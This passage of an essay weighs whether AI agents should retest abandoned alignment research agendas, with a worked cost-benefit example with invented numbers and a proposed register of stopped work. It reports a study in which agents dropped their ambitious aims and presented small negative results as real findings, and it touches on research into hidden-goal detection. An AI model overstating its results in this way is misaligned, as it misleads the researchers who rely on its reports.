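Agents do worse still when they have to decide what to test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model fees for each. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, then presented negative results from small datasets as real findings. If an agent retested a dropped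 agenda this way, people might reject a good idea for a second time.

People may not notice such mistakes. The post *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, about research runs at Arcadia Impact, reports that one run can produce a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled changes, and that researchers who read the logs often get the wrong impression. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues warn that automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect.

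Retesting has probably become easier for some agendas but hardly any easier for others. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects agents to take over experiments before conceptual research, because conceptual progress is hard to verify. He counts choosing what to measure as conceptual research. On that view, agents could already help retest sparse autoencoders on a new task, but they would help much less in deciding whether agent foundations had been on the right track.

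### A retest worked through with invented numbers

Consider an imaginary agenda, a method for detecting hidden goals that its group dropped in 2022 because the models of the time were too weak. Suppose that:

- the method has a 2% chance of working on current models
- it would be worth $5 million if it worked
- a small retest would cost $20,000 in computing and model fees
- a researcher would spend a month supervising the test instead of doing other work worth $30,000.

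If the test gave a perfectly reliable answer, its expected benefit would be 2% of $5 million, or $100,000, against a total cost of $50,000. The retest would be worthwhile even though there is a 98% chance that it would find nothing. The break-even chance of success is 1%, so the group only needs to know whether the probability is above that.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose this one detects a working method only 60% of the time and gives a positive result for 5% of methods that don't work. The expected benefit would fall to $60,000. About 6.1% of such tests would come out positive, and if each positive result led to a $200,000 follow-up study, the average cost would rise by about $12,200. The total cost would be $62,200, slightly more than the expected benefit, so the retest would no longer be worth doing.

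If agents cut the computing and model fees from $20,000 to $2,000, the total cost would fall to $44,200 and the retest would be worthwhile. Most of that cost would be for a month of the researcher's time. If the agents' results took two months to check, the extra month would cost more than the agents had saved.

A negative result wouldn't rule the method out either. By Bayes' rule, it would lower the chance that the method works from 2% to about 0.85%, because the test misses four working methods in ten. The group could reasonably stop there, and it should record how weak the test was.

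The $5 million is the weakest number. As with Huw Price's argument about cold fusion, people can justify almost any test by promising a large enough benefit. A funder can limit this by estimating the value of all the candidate agendas in the same way, and by spending first on those that lacked a tool that now exists.

### Variety or concentration

People who want to keep neglected agendas alive argue that nobody knows which ideas future AI systems will require. In 2023 Cameron Berg, Judd Rosenblatt and colleagues at the company AE Studio announced a "neglected approaches" strategy, arguing that alignment researchers had probably explored only a small part of the range of plausible ideas. Hasok Chang makes a similar argument for keeping phlogiston alongside oxygen.

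On the other side, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind want interpretability researchers to choose problems on which they can measure progress using current models. They allow open-ended exploration but want researchers to limit the time they spend on it. Their argument is strong for a small field, because a researcher who works for years without feedback may not discover that an idea is poor.

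Suppose the leading approach has a 20% chance of solving a problem, and a neglected one has a 5% chance. If they succeed or fail independently, funding both gives a 24% chance that at least one works. Putting all the money into the leading approach would be better only if the extra money raised its chance above 24%. But if both approaches depend on the same doubtful assumption, the neglected one adds less than four percentage points. A funder who wants variety should therefore look for agendas that would fail for different reasons, rather than simply fund many agendas.

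The experiments with agents give each side some support. Wen and colleagues gave nine agents different starting directions and compared them with nine that chose for themselves. The agents with assigned directions improved faster and reached a higher score, while the others soon converged on a few approaches. The team suggests that research may need diversity more than good taste. But Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely their agents explored and how well they did, and giving five agents different human ideas to start from didn't help.

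One possible explanation is that the problems differed. Existing methods had done badly on the problem Wen and colleagues chose, whereas Chen and colleagues chose well-studied failures for which the literature already described methods that worked. Variety may help more when nobody has a good method yet. Neither experiment tested the main argument for variety, though, because both teams scored ideas on current models, and supporters of neglected agendas worry mostly about future ones.

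AI agents are unlikely to try varied approaches unless someone asks them to. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on earlier published work. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian press report, describes a much larger experiment in which nearly 1,000 agents wrote 936 studies in 12 weeks, often choosing familiar topics and small variations on existing tests.

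Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only methods that another model judged novel. In a later audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Supporters of variety should expect roughly this kind of mixed result, since unusual ideas are risky even when some of them work.

Paying a team to continue a neglected agenda is expensive, but the two sides could still agree to keep its code and results usable and to retest it when a better model comes out, since both cost little. This would suit experimental agendas better than mathematical ones, where much of the knowledge is in the heads of a few people who may have moved on.

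### What a group should record when it stops

People usually can't pick up work later from the published papers alone. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, checked 100 randomly chosen papers from a leading machine learning conference. Authors had released code for 87% of the papers, but the team's AI system could find the code behind every result it traced in only 8% of them. A group that is about to disband can fix this with far less work than a stranger would need five years later.

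A useful record would include:

- **The central claim**, in words that someone else could later judge true or false, or for a method, the task it was supposed to do and how well.
- **The date and what stopped.** The group should say whether it ended the whole agenda or one project, where its people went, and whether anyone else is continuing the work under another name.
- **The reasons**, with negative results kept apart from lost money, lost staff and changed priorities. Someone outside the group should write a short second opinion, because people may prefer to blame the funding.
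- **Every serious test**, including the failures, with the models used, the number of runs and the size of effect that each test could have detected.
- **Code, data and trained models**, in a form that still runs.
- **What would justify another attempt**, such as a more capable model or a new dataset, and the cheapest experiment that would then be worth running.
- **A forecast** of the chance that specialists will return to the agenda within five and ten years, and of the chance that its central claim is right.

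The public challenge *Reproducing ICML 2026* (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, 2026) is already a rough model for the list of tests. In the summer of 2026, volunteers used coding agents to try to reproduce conference papers and published logbooks of their experiments, simplifications, failures and results. Wen and colleagues point out that research agents can record every dead end by default, which human researchers seldom do.

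Someone independent would then have to keep all the records in one register and check every entry at fixed intervals, including forgotten agendas. They would need to define what counts as a revival before the first check, and report revivals and vindications separately. If the register added agendas only when someone revived them, it would leave out those that were never revived, just as the pictures at Samothrace left out the sailors who drowned.
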